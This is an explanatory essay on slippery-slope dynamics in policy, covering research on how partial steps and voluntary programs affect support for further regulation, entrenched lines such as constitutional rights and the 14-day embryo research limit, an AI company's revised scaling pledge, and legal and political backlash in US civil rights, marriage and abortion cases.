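Werfel ran further surveys to find out why. He sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received one before, and those who ticked the most boxes showed the largest increase in opposition to government action, although they may have differed from the others in many ways. A checklist with only one very easy action made no clear difference. He also tested whether people opposed the tax because they felt morally pleased with themselves, but the results were inconclusive. Werfel prefers the explanation that people thought they had made enough progress, which is closer to what Schraub calls exhaustion than to his aversive type.

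Werfel's main comparison shows only the effect of reminding people about their efforts to save energy. He randomly assigned people to receive a checklist, but he couldn't assign them to save energy, and both groups had lived through the campaign. Scientific American says the campaign seemed to have a long-term impact, but a lasting effect of the campaign itself would have lowered support in both groups and wouldn't have appeared in the comparison. Saving energy at home is also a private act, so the experiment bears on policy steps only by analogy.

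Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from New Zealand. Researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties, and gave some of them information about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. The information reduced support for climate policy in agriculture, and was more likely to do so than to reduce support for biodiversity policies. If it had simply made people tired of government, it should have reduced support for both about equally.

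By contrast, some studies cited by Scientific American have found that people who save energy are also more likely to recycle, share rides and save water. In a commentary on Werfel's results, the psychologist Kaitlin Raimi called the effects "small" but said they "could be enough to sway the outcome of a close election," as quoted in climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) later advised campaigners to present household actions as steps toward the larger goal of limiting climate change. People who hope that A will relieve the pressure for B would presumably present A as the whole answer instead.

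### Nudges and a carbon tax

Six experiments published in 2019 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fordham University offer a closer parallel to a policy step. Participants imagined that they were policymakers and chose which measures to adopt. The modest step was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without restricting them. Electricity companies would enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The larger step was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Some of the experiments also tested retirement policy, pairing automatic enrollment in a savings plan with higher social security taxes.

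| What participants considered | People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| The same, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, green energy nudge, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% |
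| Costs stressed, unrelated retirement nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, before or after the green nudge | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Social security tax, before or after the savings nudge | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Social security tax, graduates of the same school | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, before or after the green nudge, new sample | 379 | 70% | 60% |

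Support for a tax fell in all nine comparisons that paired it with a related nudge. Four of the falls were too small to be statistically significant on their own, but the environmental experiments together show a clear effect. The retirement nudge didn't change support for the carbon tax, so participants weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The order of the questions can't explain the results either, because considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge.

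Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, which the researchers consider badly wrong. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 72 percent among people told that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, compared with 60 percent among people who had considered the nudge without that information. Telling people that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes raised support to 73 percent. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. If A relieves pressure for B because people overrate A, correcting them can therefore restore that pressure, which gives supporters of B a strong reason to do so.

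Proposing A may be enough to reduce support for B, which complicates the case for adopting A in order to prevent B. In the experiment that found 61 and 43 percent support for the carbon tax, another group learned about both measures before deciding on either, and 45 percent of them supported the tax. That is close to the 43 percent among people who had already decided whether to adopt the nudge. But more than 80 percent of both groups wanted the nudge, so even those who hadn't yet chosen it may have expected to get it. The experiments had no group that learned the nudge had been proposed and rejected, and a legislator would need that comparison before deciding whether to pass A.

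### Rules that companies set for themselves

Sometimes the people who fear B can take step A without a legislature. The political economist Neil Malhotra (2019), summarizing research with two Stanford colleagues, gives the example of JUUL, which makes nicotine vaping devices. JUUL stopped selling sweet and fruity flavors in stores, and Malhotra thinks it hoped to avoid a broader ban.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this strategy on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked whether people supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described a voluntary program and asked again. In some versions the companies promised containers with 70 percent recycled content, and in others only 30 percent. The researchers also varied whether all or only half of the companies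 in the industry took part.

Modest voluntary programs made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules, and the number of companies mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra reports simulations based on the results, in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases if companies did nothing. When every company joined a demanding program, the figure fell to 4 percent. When every company joined a weak one, it still fell to 16 percent. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective." Demanding programs that left out half the industry seem to have made only a slight difference. (He calls them "deep and shallow," but he must mean deep and narrow.)

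The simulations probably exaggerate what companies could achieve. Participants heard about a program in a survey, with no activist present to call it inadequate, and then immediately answered the same question again. Some may have changed their answer because they inferred that the new information was supposed to matter. The responses from activists and officials are still the most useful part of the study, because these are the people who would have to stop asking for B, and few other experiments have included them.

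Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found nearly the opposite in two studies of company practices such as selling cage-free eggs or using sustainable forestry. Announcements of these practices could increase support for legislation, depending on the listener's political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggest that a company's decision may alert people to a problem that needs regulation.

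The two results may be compatible, because the studies asked about different second steps. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice the company had adopted. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary program. A company that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, which makes it easier to require of everyone. The switch doesn't support a ban on egg farms, and may weaken the case for one. A voluntary step could therefore become compulsory and still reduce the demand for anything stricter.

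Companies may also gain time even if they can't prevent regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a formal model of companies, activists and regulators in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. JUUL gained little more than a year. It announced its restriction in November 2018, and in January 2020 the Food and Drug Administration said it would act against sweet- and fruit-flavored cartridges anyway.

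### How long a drop in support has to last

Participants in the experiments on nudges and company programs gave their opinion of B within minutes of hearing about A, but a legislature may not vote on B for years. None of these experiments shows whether support was still lower a month later. There are reasons to expect it to recover, since people forget, supporters of B campaign, and the original problem may get worse.

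Whether A blocks B could depend on how quickly support for B recovers. Suppose 55 percent of voters support B, A cuts this to 40 percent, and half of the remaining effect disappears every six months. Support will be 47.5 percent after six months and about 51 percent after a year. A legislature that follows majority opinion will reject B if it votes within nine months. If it votes after two years, it will pass B, as it would have without A, unless B's supporters have given up in the meantime.

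Advocates of B might give up before public opinion recovers. A movement that can't draw people to meetings or raise money for six months may lose its staff, and the legislators who sponsored B may turn to other bills. The exhaustion Schraub describes works largely by reducing attention, and a legislature that has stopped paying attention to an issue may not return to it later. This is the most plausible way for a short-lived effect to have lasting results, but surveys of individual opinion can't detect it.

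Even a lasting drop in support will change a decision only if support was close to the level that B needed. The full sample went from a majority for the tax to a majority against it in only one of the six nudge experiments. In the others, the tax either kept its majority or never had one. Most participants were volunteers from an online marketplace, so these percentages are a poor guide to an actual vote, but they show that a fall of 10 or 15 points can leave the same side with a majority.

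Legislators don't simply follow majorities. The United States has no national carbon tax, although about 70 percent of participants in several of the experiments supported one when they considered it alone. If organized opposition was already enough to defeat the next step, a further fall in public support made no difference. If an organized movement was strong enough to pass the next step despite public indifference, the first step could have reduced the pressure only by satisfying that movement.

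The thermostat studies are the best evidence on how long the relief lasts, because they track public opinion alongside actual spending over years. If Wlezien is right, the relief lasts only as long as the government maintains the spending. If a government adopts A to reduce demand for B and then lets A's budget shrink, demand for B should return.

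## The view that an entrenched line can hold

A partial step relieves the pressure for the next step (B) only while people stay satisfied with it. Someone who fears B may want a rule that would block it even if most voters came to support it, and Volokh suggests that a constitutional right could do this. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, he considers a right to own guns that rules out a total ban but allows smaller restrictions. Some gun owners would accept registration (A) if they could be sure that confiscation (B) would never follow, so having this right would let them support registration, or at least oppose it less.

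Volokh argues that constitutional limits, usually seen as obstacles to legislation, can also help it pass. They reduce what he calls the slippery slope inefficiency, in which a worthwhile measure fails because people fear it will lead to a further one. He thinks the same constitutional right might suit both moderate supporters of gun rights and moderate supporters of gun control, depending on how broad the right is and how much power each group has.

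### Trusting the courts

A right reassures people only to the extent that they trust judges to enforce it. Suppose a gun owner thinks that registration would raise the chance of confiscation by 15 percentage points. She values registration at 1 and would lose 10 from confiscation, so the added risk is an expected loss of 1.5 and she opposes registration. If she thinks the courts would block half of all attempts at confiscation, the expected loss falls to 0.75, and she should support registration. But an owner who would lose 100 from confiscation should still oppose registration unless the courts would block more than 93 percent of attempts. A constitutional right will therefore win over people who are mildly worried about the later step more easily than those who fear it most, who are also the most likely to be running the lobby groups.

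American gun politics offers a rough test of Volokh's idea. In 2008, five years after his article, the Supreme Court struck down a handgun ban in Washington, D.C., and recognized an individual right to own guns. Yet in a 2013 Quinnipiac poll, almost half of voters said universal background checks would lead to confiscation. Voters might have worried even more without the ruling. But four of the nine justices had dissented, so gun owners had some reason to doubt that the protection would last.

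Volokh also warns that judges and voters who get used to a right to own guns may come to value it more, and then reject even the modest controls that the right was supposed to make acceptable. The law would move back from A toward 0. Something like this happened in 2022, when the Supreme Court struck down a New York law, more than a century old, that required people to show a special need before they could carry a handgun in public. Supporters of A who concede a constitutional right to get a compromise may therefore lose A as well.

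A constitutional right can also disappear without any change to the Constitution's text. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh gives abortion as another example, arguing that a right that isn't absolute frees people to vote for small burdens on it. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution contained no right to abortion, and several states soon banned almost all abortions. Voters who had accepted small burdens because they thought a ban was impossible had lost that protection.

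### Equality rights

Some constitutional rights make B more likely. If a constitution guarantees equal treatment, a court may decide that A and B are too similar for a legislature to adopt A and refuse B. In 2019, for example, a Quebec judge relied partly on equality rights to strike down a limit in Canada's assisted dying law. A voter who thinks A and B are quite different may still worry that judges will disagree.

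*Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (Volokh, 2005) describes how this worked in Massachusetts. In 1989 a Boston Globe editorial assured readers that a proposed ban on discrimination against gay people would not put the state on a slippery slope toward gay marriage. Massachusetts adopted such a ban, and in 2003 its highest court cited it as one reason the state had to recognize same-sex marriages. The court reasoned that the state could hardly claim an interest in condemning homosexuality as immoral when its own legislature had prohibited discrimination against gay people. Vermont's highest court had used similar reasoning in 1999 to require civil unions.

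(The Maryland court that Schraub discusses took the same kind of law as a reason to uphold a marriage ban, so a legislature can't be sure which conclusion judges will draw. Volokh also accepts that changing attitudes may have caused both the early laws and the later rulings.)

Volokh's remedy is for courts to defer to legislatures on equality. Under the weakest American test, a court upholds a distinction if it has any rational basis, so legislatures can stop at A. This protects the line between A and B only if judges apply the test deferentially. It would not have helped in Massachusetts, where the court concluded that the marriage ban lacked even a rational basis, and the anti-discrimination law had helped it reach that conclusion.

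### Vague terms and arbitrary numbers

A line may fail even if nobody challenges it in principle. Rizzo and Whitman argue that rules are more likely to slip when they contain vague terms, because each new case closely resembles one a court has already decided. One of their examples is the law of duress, which lets people escape contracts they signed under pressure. In the eighteenth century, duress generally required imprisonment or fear of losing life or limb. By the late twentieth century, American courts accepted any wrongful act or threat that overcame a person's free will, and were left to argue about what "wrongful" and "free will" meant.

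One way to stop this is to set a numerical cutoff. A state that doesn't want to execute people with intellectual disabilities could exempt everyone with an IQ of 70 or below. Judges would then only have to check a score instead of comparing each defendant with the last. But Rizzo and Whitman point out that people can still attack the choice of number, since someone who scores 71 is hardly different from someone who scores 70. Florida's cutoff was later challenged because the state refused to consider other evidence of disability from prisoners who scored above 70. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the state could not be so rigid.

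Rizzo and Whitman suggest that a rule may last longer if it allows rare exceptions. The age of majority is 18, but in California a minor who is at least 14, lives apart from a parent or guardian and manages their own money can ask to be treated as an adult. People with the most sympathetic cases can then seek an exception instead of attacking the rule itself. But later courts may treat each exception as a precedent for the next.

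An arbitrary number can also attract defenders, as Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) explains. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever option stands out. Alexander imagines a country where 49 percent of people are atheists who hate religion and the rest are split evenly among 51 small religions. The government proposes to ban three of the religions, and members of the others go along with it because they dislike those three. If the banned believers no longer count politically, the remaining religions have 48 percent of the population and can't outvote the atheists.

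The religions would have done better to defend every religion, including those they disliked. A more careful line might protect only harmless religions, but each group would have its own list, and none could be sure that the others would come to its aid. In a real country, millions of people with different opinions can't meet to negotiate a list. They need a line that each person can find alone and expect the others to find too.

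The same reasoning applies to one person at different times. Alexander plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, another ten minutes seems harmless, and it will seem just as harmless at 12:10. Even if 12:10 were a slightly better bedtime than midnight, it would be harder to keep to, because nothing distinguishes it from 12:20. If he sees the choice as between stopping at midnight and playing all night, he has a good reason to stop.

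Sometimes people cross a conspicuous line and then stop. Alexander notes that some European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general. He suggests that tradition has turned the exception into a new line that people can defend. So anyone who predicts that giving up a line will lead to disaster should check whether there is another conspicuous line a little further on.

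### How clear a line is and how hard it is to move

People who talk about a "firm" line often confuse how clear it is with how hard it is to move. A line is clear if everyone can see whether someone has crossed it. It is hard to move if changing it requires the agreement of many people, or of people who don't want the change. The American Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" is very hard to amend but far from clear, so judges can change what it prohibits without changing the text. A shop's closing time is clear, but the owner can easily change it.

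Rizzo and Whitman use the American voting age as an example of a line with both properties. They say that because the number 18 is in the Constitution, it can't slide by increments in either direction. This is only half right, because the Twenty-sixth Amendment stops states from using age to deny the vote to citizens who are 18 or older, but doesn't stop them from letting 17-year-olds vote. People who fear B need a line that is hard to move toward B.

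The table ranks the main forms of entrenchment roughly from the most costly to change to the least.

| Form | Who can change it | How it can give way without a formal change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | A majority of judges can reinterpret it |
| Statute | A majority of the legislature, subject to any veto or special voting rule | Officials can stop enforcing it |
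| Treaty | The countries that joined it, by agreement | One government can usually withdraw |
| Professional norm | The profession's leading bodies | Members can ignore it if funders and journals let them |
| Company policy | The company's own leaders | The company can interpret it generously |

The ranking of treaties is debatable. A country needs the consent of others to amend a treaty, which can make it harder to change than a statute, but a treaty doesn't bind countries that never joined. Company policies, including any fixed prohibitions a company builds into its AI agents, rank last because the people they restrain can usually rewrite them.

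### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The best-known line of this kind in science limits how long researchers may grow human embryos. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* recounts that the British government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, after advances in in vitro fertilization (IVF). The committee's 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilization. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about that time. Before then, an embryo can split into twins.

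Warnock admitted that the 14-day limit was arbitrary, though she denied that her committee had drawn the number out of a hat. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), she defended it by saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." A limit based on when an embryo acquires moral importance might have been better reasoned, but people would never have agreed on the date.

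Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Here A is research up to 14 days and B is research on older embryos. The limit may have helped A to pass, as Volokh's argument would suggest. In 1985 the House of Commons had strongly supported, at an early stage, a bill from the Ulster Unionist politician Enoch Powell that would have stopped all embryo research. Members tempted by a total ban could more easily accept research with a definite limit.

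For its first 25 years the limit was controversial at times, but it did not hold researchers back. They could keep embryos alive for only about a week, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies the ethics of medicine and biology, notes that there was "no scientific prospect" of keeping them alive for longer than the law allowed. In 2016, two teams reported growing embryos for about 13 days. They ended the experiments to respect the limit.

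One of the teams worked at Rockefeller University in New York. No U.S. federal law set a 14-day limit, so these researchers were following a professional norm. They would have risked their reputation and perhaps their funding by ignoring it, and the limit was so well known that nobody could have crossed it by accident.

People began to question the limit as soon as it became a real constraint. BioEdge reported a call to extend it to 21 days, and a suggestion from the bioethicist John Harris that the original rule rested on outmoded values. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its guidelines, which had told scientists to stop at two weeks. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021), the society left longer studies to case-by-case review in countries whose laws allowed them,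 without setting a new limit.

Later proposals have mostly settled on 28 days. The Dutch Health Council recommended this limit in 2023, according to NL Times' *Health Council approves research on older embryos* (2023). It said scientists knew almost nothing about development between two and four weeks, when organs begin to form, and had no other way to study it. After about a month, they can study tissue from abortions instead. The British fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended an extension in 2024, also to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In a study described in BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*, members of the public largely supported a longer limit, though some worried that it could lead to genetically altered humans.

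A 28-day limit may be a better Schelling fence than a 21-day one. A proposal excerpted in Briefly's *Human embryo research* points out that a visible event marks it, the closing of the neural tube, which later forms the brain and spinal cord. Supporters can cite this event against the charge that any extension will lead to another, although opponents can reply that the primitive streak was a visible event too.

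So far no extension of the 14-day rule has become law in Britain. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a major review of the rule and planned to publish its findings in summer 2026. In December 2026 the Council's *Public dialogue* still described the rule as the limit on British research.

The Netherlands has moved a different line. Dutch law had allowed research only on embryos left over from IVF, which are too developed for studying the first hours after fertilization. On November 10, 2026, the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The bill kept the ban on placing research embryos in a womb and the 14-day limit, even though the Health Council had recommended 28 days. It was still waiting for royal assent at the start of December, according to Blaze Media's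 *The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026).

The margin was three votes, so a bill that also extended the limit might well have failed. Keeping the 14-day line may have made it easier to give up the line against creating embryos. Anyone who cared only about the age of embryos could regard this as a success for entrenchment. The surviving limit was little comfort to the Dutch Christian parties, which objected to creating embryos for experiments at all.

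New technology can also make a clear line vague. Scientists can now use stem cells, without sperm or eggs, to grow structures that resemble embryos. The Health Council thought that structures that imitate whole embryos deserved legal protection, because they might be able to develop into a person. To apply a 14-day limit, people have to agree on what counts as an embryo and when to start counting the days.

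Nobody was able to cross the limit until 2016, so its survival up to then is very little evidence that entrenchment made it hold. Since then it has restrained researchers who could probably have gone further. The scientists' society loosened its guidelines five years after the breakthrough, the regulator recommended a change after eight, and Parliament had made no change after ten. That order matches the table, since the professional norm, not the statute, was the first to give way.

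But the British limit was never strictly entrenched, because Parliament could change it with an ordinary majority. Parliament may also have left it alone more because its timetable was crowded than because it was committed to 14 days. A crowded timetable still protects a statute to some degree, because its defenders don't have to keep winning votes and its opponents have to persuade a government to spend time on an awkward subject that few voters care about. If British researchers were already losing patients, money or prestige to countries with looser laws, Parliament might find the time.

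### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, set itself a line in 2023 by promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

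Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping wouldn't help anyone. If the most careful company stops, others will still build powerful models, and less careful companies will have more influence over how they are built.

Anthropic had also found its line hard to locate. The policy tied stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In 2025 the company's tests did not prove that its newest model had this ability, but could not rule it out. Rizzo and Whitman call this empirical vagueness, which arises when a rule is well defined but people lack the knowledge to apply it.

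The new policy replaces the pledge with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out Anthropic's plans for improving its safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Outsiders can use these documents to criticize the company if it falls behind its plans, but missing a roadmap goal doesn't oblige it to stop.

Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told Time he was worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. Another weakness of the new condition is that it excuses Anthropic from pausing when a rival is close, which is when the company will be under the most commercial pressure to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

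Defenders of the change can reply that a promise the company wouldn't have kept protected nobody, and that it was more honest to withdraw it before it was tested. Even so, Anthropic would have borne most of the losses from a pause and also had the power to cancel it. British embryo researchers are restricted by the 14-day limit but have to ask Parliament to change it. A company that wants others to rely on its line would have to give someone else a say in moving it, for instance by supporting a law that also binds its competitors. Such a law would also resolve Kaplan's objection, at least in the countries that adopted it.

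## The view that a visible step provokes resistance

A bargain, a partial step or a fixed line makes the next step (B) less likely by design. The first step (A) can also make B less likely against the wishes of the people who fought for A. In Schraub's main example, same-sex couples in Maryland lost a marriage case in 2007 partly because gay and lesbian people had been winning in the legislature.

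### Why winning can weaken a legal claim

American courts usually require a law to have only a rational basis, and nearly every law passes this test. But if a law disadvantages a "suspect class," such as a racial minority, the government has to show that the law is necessary for a compelling purpose. Few laws survive this test, known as strict scrutiny. So whether a court calls a group a suspect class largely determines whether the group wins its case.

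The justification for the stricter test goes back to a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court decision. The footnote suggested that prejudice against minorities may keep ordinary politics from protecting them, and that judges should then examine the resulting laws more closely. Courts therefore consider whether a group has suffered a history of discrimination, whether its members can change the trait that defines them, whether that trait affects their ability to contribute to society, and whether the group is politically powerless. If a movement gets a legislature to pass an anti-discrimination law, that law is evidence that the group is not politically powerless.

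According to the Williams Institute's *State Courts, Federal Courts, and Legal Scholars Have Determined That LGBT People* (2009), every court that had seriously considered whether LGBT people had faced a long history of discrimination found that they had. Maryland's highest court agreed in *Conaway v. Deane*, but it also listed what gay and lesbian people had gained. State laws protected them in employment, housing, education and public accommodations. Regulations barred discrimination by social workers and chiropractors, and judges had ruled for gay parents in visitation disputes. The court considered these gains evidence of "an increasing political coming of age," so it applied the weaker legal test and upheld the ban on same-sex marriage, though it acknowledged the irony in a footnote.

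California's court, which counted such gains in the couples' favor, had even more of them to consider, including a domestic partnership law that gave same-sex couples nearly all the legal benefits of marriage. Its 2008 opinion, abridged by Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *In re Marriage Cases*, rejected the argument about political power in a few sentences. If a group had to be powerless now, the court reasoned, nobody could explain why judges still apply strict scrutiny to laws that discriminate by race, sex or religion. That seems right, and Maryland's court could have reasoned in the same way, at least about race. (Its strict test for sex discrimination came from a separate amendment to the state constitution.)

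### Whether the gains changed the result

Maryland's court gave another reason for its decision, that the scientific evidence didn't allow it to conclude that sexual orientation was an unchangeable trait. Most other courts had also refused to treat gay people as a suspect class. The ACLU's *Deane and Polyak v. Conaway* notes that the vote was 4 to 3. The result would have changed if one judge in the majority had switched sides, but it isn't clear that removing the argument about political power would have been enough.

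The dissenters in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's extracts from *Conaway v. Deane* (2007) drew other conclusions from the same record. Judge Irma Raker doubted that the state could deny same-sex couples the benefits of marriage, citing its laws against discrimination. She would have let the legislature choose between marriage and an equivalent status. Another dissenter disputed that gay people had enough power to win marriage or civil unions by statute.

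Schraub first wrote about the case on his blog in 2008. He complained that courts seemed to help minorities only when their political influence fell within a narrow range. Courts may not notice a group with too little influence, and can tell a group with too much that it doesn't need their help. He suspected that judges who wanted to protect gay people would cite the gains as proof that discrimination was outdated, while judges who didn't would cite them as proof that gay people could look after themselves.

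We can test whether the Maryland court used the gains as a pretext by imagining the state without its anti-discrimination laws. It's hard to believe that a court that upheld the ban with those protections in place would have struck it down without them. If so, the laws did not make the court less likely to strike down the ban. The doctrine might matter more to an undecided judge, or in a state where the only recent change was a single new law. Washington's highest court, which Maryland's judges quoted, had called the recent passage of one such law "particularly significant."

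Schraub points out that a pretext still lets officials avoid giving a less acceptable reason, so a critic who exposes it may force them to defend their actual view. Some officials might not be willing to do that in public.

### Old opponents and old arguments

The simplest of Schraub's sticky slopes does not depend on legal doctrine. People who opposed A can use the same arguments against B, and they may be better prepared the second time. If A passed narrowly, or before its opponents noticed it, they already have a grievance, a list of supporters and some idea of what went wrong. They have also seen from the success of the movement behind A that collective action works.

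This doesn't happen after every victory. Schraub cites the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, who argue that opposition is greatest when a movement has had moderate success. Opponents ignore a movement that looks harmless and give up when it looks unbeatable. So a small A may provoke no one, and a very large one may leave its opponents with nothing worth fighting for. A movement that can choose the size of its first step might do best to avoid a medium-sized one.

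A second danger comes from the reasons a movement gives for A. Lawyers facing skeptical judges tend to choose the least threatening argument that will win, and the court may adopt that argument in its decision. Schraub's example is the claim that the law should be colorblind, which helped civil rights lawyers attack segregation but later hindered programs that considered race to reduce inequality.

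When the Supreme Court struck down two school districts' plans for keeping their schools racially mixed in 2007, Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Robert Carter, who had represented black families in the *Brown v. Board of Education* litigation. Carter had told the Court that no state had authority to use race as a factor in giving children educational opportunities. Carter, by then a federal judge, objected that in the 1950s states had used race only to deny opportunities to black people. Schraub acknowledges that some people see the colorblind rulings as civil rights victories, so whether this slope was sticky depends partly on what one thinks the movement was for.

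People who like A and fear B may have little control over whether A provokes a backlash, but they can try to have it adopted for reasons that don't extend to B. For example, a city that allows cameras for "public safety" gives its police an argument for using them. People who fear police use could try to have the cameras approved for counting traffic instead, which gives the police no such argument. The movement that wants B will try to have the broader reason officially stated.

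### The backlash thesis

Some scholars make the stronger claim that winning A can leave a movement worse off than not winning it. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can rarely produce major social reform alone, because they control neither money nor police and depend on politicians to carry out their decisions. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional in *Brown* (1954), only about 1 percent of black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The share rose quickly only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and federal officials could withhold money from segregated schools.

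That number shows that the ruling achieved little in the South at first, but not that it made things worse. Rosenberg also thinks, though, that litigation can strengthen a movement's opponents and draw the movement's money and energy away from politics. In the second edition, in 2008, he applied this argument to same-sex marriage, after victories in a few state courts had led many more states to ban it in their constitutions.

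The legal historian Michael Klarman gives three reasons why court rulings in particular provoke backlash. Rulings make people pay attention to an issue they had been able to ignore. They anger people who resent outsiders or judges making the decision. And they can change the order in which reforms arrive, granting something the public strongly opposes before the things it would have accepted first. In this last case, the backlash comes from skipping steps, so a movement that took A before B might meet less resistance than if it went straight to B.

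In Klarman's account, black southerners had been making slow gains before 1954, such as higher voter registration. *Brown* gave white voters a single threat to unite against, and they rewarded politicians who promised the most defiance. George Wallace lost the 1958 race for governor of Alabama to a harder-line segregationist, then took a harder line himself and won in 1962. But the defiance eventually became violent. As Schraub summarizes Klarman's argument, national coverage of attacks on civil rights protesters disgusted northerners, and their change of opinion made civil rights legislation possible.

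The backlash delayed the practical effect of the ruling (A) for about a decade and then helped bring about a strong federal civil rights law (B). Segregationists would have done better to resist quietly. The historian David Garrow objected that Klarman gave *Brown* too little credit for directly encouraging black activists, including those who organized the Montgomery bus boycott. If Garrow is right, the ruling itself contributed to the protests of the 1960s, as did the backlash against it.

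Klarman gives a similar account of same-sex marriage in *From the Closet to the Altar* (2012). In 1993 Hawaii's highest court suggested that the state's ban might be unconstitutional. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. Outside the Beltway's *How Conservatives Have Moved The Goalposts On Same-Sex Marriage* attributes the act to fear that the Hawaii case would lead to such marriages nationwide. Thirteen states added bans to their constitutions in 2004 alone, after Massachusetts's court ruled for same-sex couples in 2003. Klarman nonetheless thinks litigation probably helped the cause more than it hurt it, because it got people talking about an idea that few had taken seriously.

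Winning in a legislature wasn't always safer than winning in court, though it should have been if anger at judges were the main cause. The same blog post quotes the writer Andrew Sullivan's complaint that opponents also called legislative votes undemocratic once supporters began to win them. In 2009 Maine's legislature passed a marriage law without a court order, and voters repealed it before it took effect.

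### Whether the conflict came first

Abortion is the most familiar example of the backlash thesis. The usual account is that states were gradually loosening their abortion laws until the Supreme Court went too far in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973 and created the movement that has fought abortion ever since. The Supreme Court reporter Linda Greenhouse and the law professor Reva Siegel challenged that account's timing in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (2011).

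Greenhouse and Siegel show that organized conflict over abortion was well under way before Roe v. Wade. The Catholic Church had been building an opposition movement since the 1960s, in response to reform in the states. New York legalized most early abortions in 1970. Two years later its legislature voted to repeal the law, but the governor vetoed the repeal. Reformers in Michigan and North Dakota lost referendums in November 1972. Greenhouse and Siegel also describe how Richard Nixon's strategists used abortion to attract Catholic voters who usually supported Democrats.

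This happened while the public was fairly relaxed about abortion. In a 1972 Gallup poll that Greenhouse and Siegel cite, 64 percent of Americans agreed that the decision should be left to a woman and her doctor, including 68 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats. The parties did not take their present positions until years after *Roe*. Greenhouse and Siegel think party strategists' search for new voters explains this delay better than a public backlash against the court does.

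They make it hard to believe that the ruling started the conflict. *Roe* may still have made it worse by giving opponents in every state a common target and forcing them to seek a national remedy. Some of their evidence supports the broader claim that A provokes resistance, because the early opponents were reacting to state reforms. But it undermines the idea that a movement can avoid resistance by staying out of court.

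Siegel had already questioned whether resistance is such a bad sign. In *Roe Rage* (2007), she and Robert Post, also a law professor, argue that conflict over court decisions is a normal way for the public to influence what the Constitution means. People who organize against a ruling still treat the Constitution as theirs, and their arguments can change how judges and officials understand it. Post and Siegel worry that judges who try to avoid every backlash will fail to protect people whose rights are unpopular.

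This argument is about how much weight to give a backlash, and it can be right even if backlash is common. A judge who accepts it may grant A while expecting a backlash. But a person who fears B still wants to know how likely the backlash is to stop B.

### Public opinion and turnout

"Backlash" can mean at least three things. Ordinary people may change their minds about B, people who already opposed B may work harder against it, or opponents may succeed in changing the law. People often confuse these, partly because all three can produce the same election result.

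An example shows how the first two differ. Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 520 favor B and 480 oppose it. If half of each group votes in a referendum, B wins by 260 to 240. Now suppose A passes and angers the 480 opponents of B, so that 60 percent of them vote, while turnout among supporters stays the same. B loses by 288 to 260, although nobody has changed their mind and a survey of all 1,000 voters would show no backlash.

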